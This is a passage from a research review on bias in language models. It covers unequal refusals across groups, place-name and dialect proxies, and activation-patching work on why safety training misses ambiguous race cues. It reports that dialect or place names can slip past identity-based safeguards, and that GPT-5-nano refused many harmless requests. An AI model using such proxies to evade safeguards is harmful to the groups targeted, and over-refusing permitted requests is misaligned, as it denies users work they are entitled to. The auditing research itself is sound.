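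A judge can also be more accurate for some groups than for others. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human ones and found F1 scores of 0.75 for text about Asian people, 0.76 for Black people and 0.96 for Christians. *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given only a written policy, labelled 61 percent of non-hateful posts about Africans as hate speech, but only 14 percent of those about women. The test included only 137 non-hateful posts across eight groups, so the rate for each group is imprecise. Still, errors of this size could create a false gap between groups in the rate of harmful answers, or hide a real one.

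Judges that rely on group names are a particular problem for tests of proxies. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, found that the services often used identity terms to predict hate speech and missed hostile messages without such terms. Such a service would probably pass a demeaning passage about a district, so a study that used it as the judge would count the model's output as acceptable.

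Automated scoring can miss a refusal gap. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) asked three small models about everyday situations, such as renting out a room, involving a person with a mental health condition who was either American or North Korean. Gemma 3 and Mistral never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. When the requests asked for a decision instead of an opinion, it refused 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans. Many bias audits discard refusals before scoring, which removes this difference from the data. Kashif and colleagues put the refusals back and ran seven scoring tools. The judges that could distinguish biased text from unbiased text mostly scored a polite refusal as unbiased, so North Koreans appeared better treated than when refusals were discarded. A judge that reads one answer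 at a time cannot detect that the model answered the same request about the other group.

Trivial details can distort refusal counts. Llama wrote some refusals with a curly apostrophe in "can't", but the search pattern initially matched only straight apostrophes. It missed 20 refusals, all about North Koreans, which lowered the ratio in the decision requests from 1.76 to 1.15.

Comparing groups can reveal differences that low toxicity scores miss. *Harm Laundering in GPT Models* (Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed, 2026) analysed 450,000 completions about women and men by OpenAI models from GPT-2 to GPT-5. Sexual violence was common in GPT-2's text about women but had disappeared by GPT-4. But over the same period, the variety of topics in text about women fell from 91 to 58 percent of the variety in text about men.

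### Tests on newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025. The evidence on newer models is mixed, and much of it comes from requests for something other than insults.

Becker and colleagues requested both hostile and harmless text about 34 groups, sometimes inside a known jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. GPT-5-nano and the open model GPT-OSS, both released in 2025, wrote nothing hateful about any group. GPT-4 had produced 312 hateful samples in an earlier run of the same test but produced none this time. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model still produced 1,253. The OpenAI models therefore showed no gap between groups in hateful output, but GPT-5-nano also refused many harmless requests. It declined 1,521 of 1,836 requests, and only half of the requests were hostile, so it must have declined at least 603 harmless ones. It was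 probably reacting to the jailbreaks, which were used in two-thirds of all requests.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) sent open models pairs of questions about conflicts between countries and counted the pairs in which a model refused only one version. These one-sided refusals are the measure that matters for substitution. GPT-OSS-120B refused more questions overall than Qwen3.5 (21 percent versus 11 percent) but had one-sided refusals in fewer pairs (3.8 percent versus 12 percent). When Qwen3.5 refused at least one version of a question, it answered the other nearly three-quarters of the time, compared with about one time in six for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemma 4 and Mistral Small 3.2 had no one-sided refusals because they hardly refused anything.

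Some one-sided refusals happen by chance. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, and *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) describes refusal as non-deterministic, so a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Sending the identical request twice would show how often the decision changes by itself, and only changes beyond that rate can be attributed to the group named. Chance matters less for Khorramrouz and Levy's results, even though they ran their experiment only once, because each rate for a single group averages over 800 templates.

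Image models' refusal rates also differ by group, though the differences don't always follow a ranking by privilege. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, a GPT model asked to alter portraits refused more often when the request mentioned "gay" than "straight", and more often for Asian and Hispanic identities than for Black or White ones. In *VISTA* (2026), which asked models about photographs of people, Qwen2-VL refused 51 percent of the time for Asian faces and 35 percent for Black faces. Four of the other five models hardly refused at all. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that refusals can also depend on who is asking, in models that included Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna.

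### Whether unequal refusal is a fault

Khorramrouz and Levy treat unequal refusal as a form of bias. In their view, the answer should have stayed the same because only the group changed. This assumes that the right answer doesn't depend on which group is targeted.

Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reject that assumption. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as "difference unaware", meaning that a model could get a perfect score by ignoring group differences. They argue that a good model should sometimes take such differences into account. Drawing on Matsuda (1989) and Lepoutre (2022), they hold that an assumption does more harm when it fits an existing stereotype, so assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist is worse than assuming it of an atheist. Their benchmark asks models which of two assumptions is more harmful.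 For some questions the right answer is that both are equally bad, so a model that always picked one would also do badly. By this reasoning, a model that protects Muslims more than atheists may be judging the harm correctly.

The same text can do more harm when it targets one group than another, but this justifies unequal refusal only near the point where a model should start refusing. Suppose harm runs from 0 to 10 and a model should refuse anything above 5. A vicious text might score 9 when it targets a persecuted minority and 7 when it targets a secure majority, so the model should refuse both. A gentle joke might score 2 and 1, so the model should write both. Only a request in between, with scores of perhaps 6 and 4, should get different answers. If harm explains the gaps in refusal between groups, they should be concentrated among requests of moderate severity.

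Claude's 67.5-point gap doesn't fit this pattern easily, because it includes at least 14 light-hearted requests and at least 14 hostile ones. A defender of Claude could reply that a rich person's friendly joke about the poor still hurts, and that a hostile joke about the rich hardly matters. Kim and colleagues would reject the second claim, because they want models to refuse malicious requests and allow benign ones in both directions. But they agree with Wang and colleagues that a remark's meaning can depend on who says it to whom, and they want models to consider identity when interpreting one.

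Another experiment by Kim and colleagues gives a stronger reason to doubt that models are weighing harm. They showed the models jokes about a group to which neither the speaker nor the listener belonged, and asked whether the speaker meant well. When a White person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, the models called the intention malicious 73 percent of the time. When the Black person told the same joke to the White person, they did so 44 percent of the time. The joke did the same harm to Chinese people either way, so the models seem to have reacted to the combination of White speaker and Black listener. This experiment measured judgements of intention, and a model's refusals may work differently.

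The rankings in Khorramrouz and Levy's data are also hard to explain by harm alone. Taoists are a small minority in most countries, yet they were the least protected religious group in every model, plausibly because safety training seldom mentions them. And if every model's ranking reflected how vulnerable each nationality is, the rankings should have agreed more closely on the nationalities below Mexicans. Having people rate the severity of each template for each target would help, because researchers could then check whether the gaps are largest in the middle of the scale. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure severity, and *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* acknowledges that its benchmarks do not account for the history that makes the same phrase worse for some groups.

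Khorramrouz and Levy's templates also make this question harder to settle. They selected prompts generic enough to fit any group, which excluded accusations with a particular history, such as the claim that Jews control the media. The harm differs most between targets in those cases. Swapping the group name gives the cleanest comparison for insults that could apply to anyone, but a real user with a grudge is more likely to choose an insult specific to the target.

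Even a justified gap can be exploited. Someone who thinks insults to the majority do little harm could accept Llama writing them, but not redirecting them at a minority. The finished text demeaned a group that the model had refused to demean when asked directly, so the rewriting step failed whether or not the gap is justified.

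## Audits that ask about places instead of peoples

Most of the swaps described so far replace one named people with another, or a poor person with a rich one, and none replaces a minority with the district where it lives. The closest evidence comes from audits in which researchers have chatbots compare places, for example by asking which of two countries has smarter people. These audits show what a model associates with a place name and how readily it judges the people there. They don't request hostile essays, so they can't show directly whether a place name would get a model to write one it would otherwise refuse.

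### Twenty million choices between two places

In *The silicon gaze* (2026), Kerche, Zook and Graham asked GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025. Each question compared two places on one quality, such as whether Germany or Brazil is safer, and the model had to name one of them. The 311 qualities included bread, business climate, beauty and smell. The researchers avoided questions with an official answer, such as which country has more people.

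| Places compared | Number of places | Questions per quality |
|---|---|---|
| Countries and territories | 197 | 38,612 |
| US cities | 91 | 8,190 |
| UK cities | 79 | 6,162 |
| New York neighbourhoods | 73 | 5,256 |
| London neighbourhoods | 51 | 2,550 |
| US states | 50 | 2,450 |
| Rio de Janeiro neighbourhoods | 38 | 1,406 |
| Brazilian states | 27 | 702 |

Each pair of places on a list appears in two questions, so a list of n places needs n × (n − 1) questions for each quality. For countries that is 197 × 196, or 38,612. The eight lists together need 65,328 questions for each quality, or 20.3 million for 311 qualities. Neighbourhoods, which most resemble the imaginary district, account for 14 percent of the total.

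Kerche and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders because in early tests the model always picked the first-named country on some questions. A place gains a point if the model picks it both times and loses a point if the model picks the other both times. If the two answers conflict, neither place scores. A country's total can therefore range from −196 to 196.

The researchers had to compare every pair because the model's choices did not form a consistent order. The model might pick A over B and B over C, but C over A. Each then wins once and loses once, so all three score zero, as they would if the model had no preference.

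Ties and refusals made up about 16 percent of the country comparisons. They were most common for insulting personal traits, such as ugliness, stupidity, laziness and stinginess, and least common for traits of a society, such as safety, corruption and political stability. The countries were the same for every trait, so a rule that reacted only to country names could not produce this difference. Kerche and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning from human feedback taught the model to avoid judging individuals but not societies, much as content policies distinguish a people from its state.

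However, their category combines refusals, such as answering "neither", with ties, which can occur because the model picks whichever country comes first. The internet has more text about which countries are safe than about which are stingy, so some of the extra ties may come from a lack of information rather than caution. Separate counts of ties and refusals would show how much of the difference safety training could explain.

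### Rankings of intelligence and beauty

Asked where people are smarter, the model put every high-income country in the top category, along with several emerging economies such as China and India. Among African countries, only Tunisia and South Africa ranked above the middle, and most were at the bottom. Within Brazil, the model put São Paulo, the Federal District and Minas Gerais at the top and rated northern states such as Amazonas far lower. The higher-rated states are richer and get more national media coverage. The low-rated regions have mostly mixed-race, Black or Indigenous populations.

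Kerche and colleagues think the model's answers reflect how often words about cleverness appear near a place's name. They argue that in Brazil this reproduces an old association between race and intelligence, even though the questions don't mention race or any ethnic group.

When the audit asked about the beauty of neighbourhoods in London, New York and Rio, the model favoured areas with more white residents, more affluent residents, or both. The audit reports the same pattern for questions about ugliness, ignorance and smell.

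The University of Oxford's *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* makes the stronger claim that the neighbourhood rankings closely follow existing social and racial divides. Kerche and colleagues did not calculate how closely. They say in a note that they left correlations with other data for later work and that their discussion is interpretive. They compared the rankings with their own knowledge of the cities, and they chose Brazil, the UK and the US partly because they know those countries well. Comparing the rankings with census data on income and ethnicity for New York's 73 neighbourhoods would allow a much firmer conclusion.

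They list five kinds of bias, including "proxy bias", in which a model substitutes something countable for a quality that is hard to measure, such as Michelin stars for good food or venture capital for an entrepreneurial spirit. The term is easy to misread here because it doesn't refer to a district's name standing in for the minority that lives there.

### What a forced choice does to an answer

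Kerche and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer to a repeated question 97 percent of the time, but a weak preference is enough to produce that stability. They had set the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to 0.1. Compared with the usual setting of 1, this raises the odds between two answers to the tenth power. If the model would pick one country over another by 60 to 40 at the usual setting, the odds go from 1.5 to 1 to about 58 to 1, and two runs of the question then agree about 97 percent of the time.

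They also acknowledge that a forced choice suppresses nuance. When they asked ChatGPT in its ordinary chat window for the best country in the world, it gave a long answer with several criteria, but the countries it mentioned were still all rich and mostly Western. The hedging made the preference weaker but did not remove it.

Models differ a good deal in how often they decline to choose when told to. *Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test from the summer of 2024 that used 100 questions, each offering two regions and no good reason to prefer either. GPT-3.5 picked a region 95 times, GPT-4o 58 times and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25 times. The score ignores which region a model picked, so a model that picked at random would look as biased as one that always picked the richer country.

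*Never tell an AI you're from Naples* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) used the pairwise method to rank European cities by the intelligence of their people with four open models (Gemma 3, Mistral, the French Lucie and the Polish PLLuM). All four put Stockholm and Vienna at or near the top, and Sofia, Marseille and Naples near the bottom. As a check, Kayser-Bril then used a made-up word for a quality that doesn't exist, and every model ranked the cities on that too. Lucie and PLLuM put Vienna or Stockholm first for almost anything. Only Gemma's ranking for stupidity ran opposite to its ranking for intelligence.

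Some models, then, seem to favour certain city names regardless of the question. Kerche and colleagues' neighbourhood results are less open to this objection if, as their note implies, the areas chosen for beauty were not also chosen for ugliness, because a model that simply favoured the names of rich neighbourhoods would have chosen them both times.

Their choice of model raises a smaller doubt. They used GPT-4o-mini because it disagreed with the larger GPT-4o on only 3 percent of choices, but they describe checking this for just one quality, friendliness to LGBTQ+ people, which is a trait of a society. The two models could differ more on insulting personal traits, where safety training matters most.

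### Earlier evidence of sorting by place

Within days of its release, ChatGPT was writing code that sorted people by country. On 4 December 2022, Steven Piantadosi of the University of California, Berkeley, posted code the chatbot had written to decide whether a person should be tortured. The Intercept (2022) reported that the code's output was yes for people from North Korea, Syria or Iran. Its reporter requested similar programs to assess the security risk posed by travellers. According to Futurism's *ChatGPT Racism*, ChatGPT's responses in several cases included warnings that such judgements could be discriminatory, but it still wrote the programs.

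Those three countries shared a hostile relationship with the United States and a great deal of bad press in English, but not an ethnicity. The code singled out North Koreans but not South Koreans, though both are ethnically Korean. These are anecdotes about a model that OpenAI replaced long ago, but they suggest that a model can associate a country's name with its foreign policy.

Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, made the first large measurements of this kind of bias to include residents' character as well as ordinary geography. They had five models rate about 2,000 locations around the world from 0.0 to 9.9. The models ranked places fairly accurately on facts such as rainfall and population density. The models also rated the residents' likability, attractiveness, morality, intelligence and work ethic.

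Manvi and colleagues compared these personal ratings with infant survival, which they used as a measure of living conditions. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated. For ratings of intelligence, the correlation was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.67 for Gemini Pro and 0.65 for Mixtral, but only 0.22 for GPT-4 Turbo and 0.18 for Llama 2. Infant survival predicted the personal ratings better than population density or night-time lighting did.

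Refusal played little part in this, since the researchers had written their requests to avoid it. The models answered at least 98 percent of the time, except that Mixtral answered only 67 percent of the questions about intelligence and 92 percent of those about morality. Manvi and colleagues gave models credit for declining by defining a bias score as

B = ρ × MAD × a²

where ρ is the correlation with infant survival, MAD is the average distance of the ratings from their mean, and a is the share of questions answered. Squaring a means that a model that answered half the questions would have its score cut to a quarter. Averaged over the five traits, Gemini Pro scored 0.54 and GPT-4 Turbo 0.10.

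GPT-4 Turbo scored low because it gave nearly every location the same rating. Its ratings for intelligence differed from their mean by only 0.03 points on average, compared with 1.97 for infant mortality. Manvi and colleagues then derived finer ratings from the probabilities the model assigned to each possible first digit, and the correlation for intelligence rose from 0.22 to 0.59. Safety training may have taught the model to write the same number everywhere while leaving the underlying preference in place. A forced choice would expose such a preference, because the model couldn't give two places the same number.

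On a few forced-choice questions, GPT-3.5 recommended Africa over Europe in all 30 answers about seeing wildlife or deserts. It recommended Europe in all 50 answers about meeting people who were likable, attractive, moral, intelligent or hard-working.

### Debates between regions

In *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes*, Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata (2025) asked models for longer text. Each request described a debate between a "modern" expert and a "stereotyped" one, and the model had to assign the experts to two of five groups: Westerners, Arabs, Indians, South Asians and Africans. The debates covered women's rights, terrorism, religion and economic backwardness. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek-Chat and Llama 3 70B together wrote about 100,000 debates in seven languages.

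A model that favored no group would give each one the stereotyped role in about 20 percent of debates. In English debates about terrorism, the four models gave it to Arabs in between 89 and 99.5 percent of them. Their choices varied more in the debates about backwardness. GPT-4o chose Africans in 58 percent of those, while Claude chose Arabs in 62 percent and Africans in under 9 percent. The request set the two experts' positions, but the models wrote the arguments, including moral justifications for violence that they attributed to a whole people.

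The language of the request could change which group a model stereotyped. In debates about women's rights, Llama gave the stereotyped role to Arabs 86 percent of the time in English, but in Hindi it gave the role to Indians 71 percent of the time. In debates about backwardness, GPT-4o cast Africans in the role 58 percent of the time in English and 77 percent of the time in Nigerian Pidgin. A safeguard tested only in English could therefore miss the group most at risk in another language.

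The word "stereotyped" in the request makes the results harder to interpret, because a model could respond by reporting whom people stereotype. Saeed and colleagues reply that the label alone would not make the target change with the language. But stereotypes vary between languages, so a model that was only reporting them could show the same change. The researchers suggest calling the speakers "Expert A" and "Expert B", but did not test this. The percentages also cover only valid debates, so they don't measure how often a model refused.

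The labels also overlap. "Arabs" refers to a people and "Africans" to the inhabitants of a continent, and most South Asians are Indians. The models chose Indians for the stereotyped role thousands of times, but the figure for South Asians was 0.0 percent for every model, topic and language. Either the models avoided the label "South Asians" or the scoring merged it with "Indians". If the models avoided it, replacing a group's name with that of the surrounding region can change the result completely, even when most people in the region belong to that group.

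### Newer models

Most tests of newer models have not examined rankings of places. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude 4.6 Opus, write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each request fixed one trait of the main character and left the model to invent the rest. The researchers looked for traits that appeared together at least twice as often as expected, and 247 people in the UK judged which of these pairings reinforced harmful stereotypes.

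Each model produced between 20 and 45 harmful pairings, some of which concerned where characters lived or came from. In English, the models tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated. They portrayed rural characters as illiterate almost only in languages associated with developing countries.

When Le Jeune and colleagues asked the models to judge the same pairings, the models underrated the harm of stereotypes about immigration status, income and education, and overrated it for gender. That is roughly what one would expect if their judgments came from the usual lists of protected characteristics, which include gender but rarely income. Religion doesn't fit this explanation, because it is on every such list and the models also underrated the harm of religious stereotypes.

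A model that does well on one bias test may not do well on another. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied ten tests, largely about gender, to ten recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Two established tests found almost no bias in most of the models, while others found a lot, and the model ranked worst varied from test to test.

Kerche and colleagues' rankings also have no baseline, since nobody knows what the right answer about stinginess would be. *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (2026) provides one for states by comparing each model's choices with an unbiased reference. In a task about which countries are uncooperative, every model chose China more often than the reference in six of eight cases, and the UK less often in six or seven. For Russia, the models matched the reference in five cases and exceeded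 it in three. A state's poor ranking therefore doesn't always indicate bias, at least when the question is about what governments do.

### What a place name carries

If a model ranks a mostly Black neighbourhood low, it may be reacting to race, poverty or years of crime reports. Much of the evidence supports wealth as the explanation. Ratings correlated with infant survival in Manvi and colleagues' work, and Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, found a similar pattern in 16 open models using 1.9 billion data points. They swapped country names in sentences that already contained the answer. For example, if a sentence states that a country's funding claims collapsed when its partners checked them, the country is not credible, whichever country is named. The models still judged the richest countries more favourably than the poorest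 on every task.

Wealth can't explain everything, though. Kerche and colleagues' model ranked Iran first for its poetry and Nigeria high for its music. San Francisco is one of the richest cities in the United States, but Axios' *What ChatGPT thinks about San Francisco* (2026) reports that the city did poorly on the attractiveness of its residents and came first for drug use.

News coverage seems to matter as well. Elbouanani and colleagues found that models treated Israel more favourably than the average country on three tasks, but much less favourably when the task was to detect breaches of international law. Israel's wealth and population are the same in every task, but the relevant news stories differ. Such coverage can also affect ordinary people. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) found that models simulating survey respondents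 relied on assumptions about a respondent's country.

GPT-3.5's ratings depend considerably on the place name itself. Manvi and colleagues gave the model each location's coordinates, address and nearby places. Removing the address cut the correlation between its attractiveness ratings and infant survival from 0.50 to 0.34, and restoring only the state and country raised it to 0.49. They also mapped the model's intelligence ratings around San Francisco Bay, which were low for Oakland and high for the area around Palo Alto. They attribute the difference to wealth, but Oakland also has a far larger share of Black residents than Palo Alto, so the difference could reflect either wealth or race.

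Comparing rich and poor minority neighbourhoods with rich and poor majority neighbourhoods would help to separate the effects of wealth and ethnicity. A model that ranks by wealth would put both kinds of rich neighbourhood on top, while one that ranks by ethnicity would put both kinds of majority neighbourhood on top. This comparison is difficult in real cities because they tend to have few rich minority neighbourhoods, and those may also get different press coverage.

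The cause matters to a developer because bias learned from crime reporting needs a different remedy from bias learned from racial stereotypes. It matters less to the people in the imaginary district. If a model generates text calling them stupid because the district is poor, 90 percent of the people insulted still belong to the minority.

People can ask such questions without attacking anyone. A family choosing between two neighbourhoods has good reason to ask which is safer. It is much harder to think of a use for a ranking of neighbourhoods by the ugliness of their residents. GPT-4o-mini's ties and refusals are roughly consistent with this difference, but Kerche and colleagues' figures are for countries, and the model may be less careful about neighbourhoods.

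They also did not ask the same questions about peoples. GPT-4o-mini might have ranked ethnic groups by intelligence just as readily when it had to answer with a single name, in which case the place names made no difference. Asking each question once about a minority and once about its district, in the same format, would show whether they did.

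## Names, dialect and ambiguous words: what happens inside the model

Like a place name, a surname, a dialect or a word with a second meaning can imply a group. Researchers have mostly studied these signals by having models judge people. They have sometimes counted refusals, but have hardly ever requested insults. Their results can still show whether a model that has learned to be cautious about a group stays cautious when the text only hints at that group.

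### Dialect and first names

Sociolinguists sometimes play listeners recordings in two dialects and ask what each speaker is like. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this technique for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated them into standard American English. Using prompts that never mentioned race, they then measured how much probability 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, assigned to adjectives such as "intelligent" as descriptions of each writer.

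When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the five adjectives it linked to them most strongly were all positive, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". The five it linked most strongly to African American English were all negative, including "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they favoured conviction 68.7 percent of the time for African American English and 62.1 percent for standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they favoured a death sentence over a life sentence 27.7 percent of the time for African American English and 22.8 percent for standard English.

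Human feedback seems to have changed only the openly stated attitudes. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the leading adjectives for African Americans averaged −0.22 in GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without human feedback, and 1.05 in GPT-3.5, which it trained with it. The adjectives for the dialect barely moved, from −1.15 to −1.03, and that change could be chance. OpenAI may have changed more than the feedback between the two models, but Hofmann and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that developers filter out and train against the racism they recognise, and few test for dialect. A commentary from July 2026, *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, still describes safety training as reducing overt bias with no apparent effect on covert bias. Newer evidence supports this for dialect but is more complicated for names.

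Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, put more than four million yes-or-no questions about short texts to 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the study used 35 pairs of texts with the same content, one in African American English and one in standard English. The models labelled the African American English version professional in tone 77 percentage points less often and toxic 9 points more often. They labelled its writer hireable 31 points less often and intelligent 18 points less often.

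The largest of these gaps, for professionalism, is the least informative, since a model could label a text unprofessional because most offices expect standard English, without judging the writer negatively. That explanation doesn't account for the gap for intelligence. The texts also combined many features of the dialect, and Hofmann and colleagues found that denser use of such features produced stronger stereotypes, so ordinary writing might produce smaller gaps.

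First names had a much weaker effect. Törnberg inserted them into 211 short biographies and asked 39 questions about the people described. Models labelled people with typically Black names aggressive 1.2 points more often than people with typically White names, and self-disciplined 6.0 points less often. The direction was the same in 18 of the 19 models for both traits, but the gap was statistically significant in only one model for aggression and seven for self-discipline. Random noise is unlikely to explain agreement among so many models, but they were all given the same names and biographies, so a quirk of those materials could have shifted all their answers in the same direction.

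All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average, but rated writers of African American English as less hireable. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest for auditors to find. Auditors can test for name bias by swapping the name on a CV and comparing the scores, but testing for dialect bias takes more work.

The figures cover only the questions that a model answered. Claude Haiku 4.5 completed only 70 percent of the questions about names because its safeguards blocked many about negative traits, and Törnberg treated the unanswered questions as missing data. The study therefore measures the content of models' answers about people, but not how often names trigger refusals.

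### Refusals that depend on the user

Two studies did count refusals, though in both the signal was about the person making the request, not the request's target. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, had GPT-3.5 write introductions for imaginary users, then sent it more than 225,000 sensitive requests, each preceded by one of these introductions. Some requests were for restricted information, and others were for left-wing or right-wing arguments. GPT-3.5 refused right-wing requests 44 percent of the time for self-described conservatives and 76 percent for liberals. It refused left-wing requests 68 percent of the time for conservatives and 40 percent for liberals.

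GPT-3.5's refusals also varied with the user's favourite American football team. It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5 points for restricted information, 7 for right-wing requests and 10 for left-wing ones. Li and colleagues suspected that the model was inferring politics from the team. To test this, they took the model's refusal rates on each request for a team's fans and correlated them with its rates for conservatives and for liberals. They then subtracted the liberal correlation from the conservative one to score how much more the model treated those fans like conservatives than like liberals. Across teams, this score had a correlation of 0.42 with how Republican the real fans were.

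A team's name is therefore a weak proxy for politics, since a correlation of 0.42 means that the fans' politics account for about 18 percent of the variation between teams. Politics can't explain the Chargers result, because GPT-3.5 refused Chargers fans more often on both left-wing and right-wing requests. The introductions, which the model wrote itself, could be responsible. There were only five for each team, and Li and colleagues found that refusals of restricted information differed significantly between sets of introductions for the same ethnic group.

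Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond when users state their identity and when they imply it through dialect. They asked two open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL-8B, to complete 2,219 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. In some versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man. In others, he skipped the introduction and wrote the instruction in African American English, Singlish (a Singaporean variety of English) or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 points higher for the self-described Black user than for the self-described White one, and much lower when the instruction was in dialect. They conclude that dialect bypasses safeguards that depend on explicit identity terms.

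Of Gemma's 1,743 refusals, only 38 were outright. The other 1,705 were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. Gemma evaded 630 times when the user said he was Black, 116 times when he used African American English, and 95 times when he used standard English without an introduction. These counts support a narrower conclusion, that leaving out the introduction removed most of the evasions. African American English produced slightly more evasions than plain standard English, and only Singlish, with 16, produced fewer.

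The requests were also harmless. An introduction followed by half a sentence may have made it less clear what Gemma was supposed to complete, although this wouldn't explain why "Black" caused more trouble than "White". Haq and Saldías leave open whether dialect would affect refusals of malicious requests, including requests for hate speech.

### "Black" as a colour and as a race

In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) propose a mechanism by which safety training could protect a group when a request clearly refers to it but not when the reference is ambiguous. They used the words "black" and "white", which can mean races or colours, to compare two versions of Llama 3. The base version has had only pre-training, while the aligned version has also had later training, including safety training.

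Their 9,232 prompts were either explicit or implicit. Explicit prompts asked how much the model agreed with a statement linking "black" to something negative, such as guilt or a weapon. An unbiased model should never agree, so the ideal score is 0 percent. Implicit prompts gave the model a set of words to pair up. A model with no preference would pair the negative word with "black" half the time, so the ideal score is 50 percent.

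In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, explicit bias fell from 49.6 percent in the base version to 8.1 percent in the aligned one, while implicit bias rose from 64.1 to 91.4 percent. Adding a cue that "black" and "white" were colours left the aligned model's implicit bias almost unchanged, at 93.6 percent, but replacing the words with typically Black and White first names lowered it to 38.5 percent. The aligned model behaved as if the words were colours unless something clearly indicated race.

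To check this interpretation, Sun and colleagues examined the internal states of the smaller 8-billion-parameter version. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word. These numbers carry information about the word and its context. The researchers used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another:

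1. They ran the model on an implicit prompt and saved the activations for "black" or "white" at one layer.
2. They asked the model whether a placeholder word referred to a race or a colour, and recorded the probability of each answer.
3. They asked the same question again, but replaced the placeholder's activations with the saved ones.
4. They recorded how far each probability had moved, and averaged the result over all the layers.

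The difference between the two movements is the race-blind score:

r = ΔP(colour) − ΔP(race)

If patching raises the probability of "colour" from 0.40 to 0.54 and lowers that of "race" from 0.40 to 0.35, the score is 0.14 − (−0.05) = 0.19. A positive score means that the activations carry more information about colour than about race, and a negative score means the reverse.

For the ambiguous prompts, the aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as when the prompt said the words were colours (0.189). With first names it scored −0.345, so it could represent race when the signal was clear. The base model's scores were all between −0.1 and 0, close to an even balance. In another test, the models described their own activations in words, and the aligned model mentioned race 74 percent less often than the base model.

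Sun and colleagues infer that safety training makes a model cautious when its activations represent race. If an ambiguous word leads the model to represent only a colour, that caution does not take effect, and the model completes the association it learned in pre-training. One of their results fits this explanation only loosely. On explicit prompts, where the aligned 70-billion-parameter model showed little bias, the smaller model's race-blind score was 0.005, an even balance rather than a lean towards race.

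### Making the model represent race

If a missing representation of race causes the bias, supplying one should reduce it. Sun and colleagues saved activations from a phrase in which "black" and "white" clearly meant races, then inserted them into the implicit prompts. Implicit bias in the 8-billion-parameter model fell from 97.3 to 71.2 percent, removing slightly more than half of the excess over 50 percent. The association with weapons fell the most, from 90 to 57.5 percent. The insertion worked best in the early layers and did little or nothing after layer 18 of 32, so the model apparently has to represent race early for it to affect the answer.

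The researchers also fine-tuned the model on 431 examples in which the question used "black" and "white" ambiguously and the answer treated them as races. This lowered implicit bias to 42.4 percent. Training only the early layers worked about as well, while training only the later ones left implicit bias at 58.7 percent. Early-layer training also reduced explicit bias from 61.1 percent to 11.5 percent. Training all the layers reduced it to 0.5 percent, but the model then failed to answer 16.8 percent of questions clearly, compared with 3.7 percent after early-layer training and 0.7 percent before fine-tuning.

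Fine-tuning had a larger effect than the insertion, but it is weaker evidence for the mechanism. At least some of the example answers went beyond race and described unfair treatment at work. The model may therefore have learned to talk about racial disparities, which could discourage stereotypes even if its representation of the ambiguous words did not change.

The choice of model is a bigger problem. Sun and colleagues wanted to explain why the 70-billion-parameter model showed little explicit bias but a great deal of implicit bias. However, they studied the mechanism mainly in the 8-billion-parameter model, which was heavily biased in both tests, with an explicit bias of 61.1 percent before any intervention. They attribute this to weaker alignment in smaller models, but it means that the smaller model lacked the contrast the mechanism is supposed to explain.

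The implicit test also may not measure racial bias at all. Many revolvers are black, and English has long used "black" for bad things and "white" for innocent ones. A model that treated the words as colours could make the same pairings without associating them with Black people. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased whenever someone could plausibly interpret it as racial. This makes sense if the concern is how the output affects a reader, but it doesn't show that the model's associations are about race.

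The idea may still apply to the imaginary district, whose name can mean either a place or the people who live there. If a model represents only the place, then under this mechanism any caution it has learned about the minority should stay inactive. Sun and colleagues tested only two words in one family of models, and they inferred from the biased answers that the safeguard was inactive, without measuring it directly.

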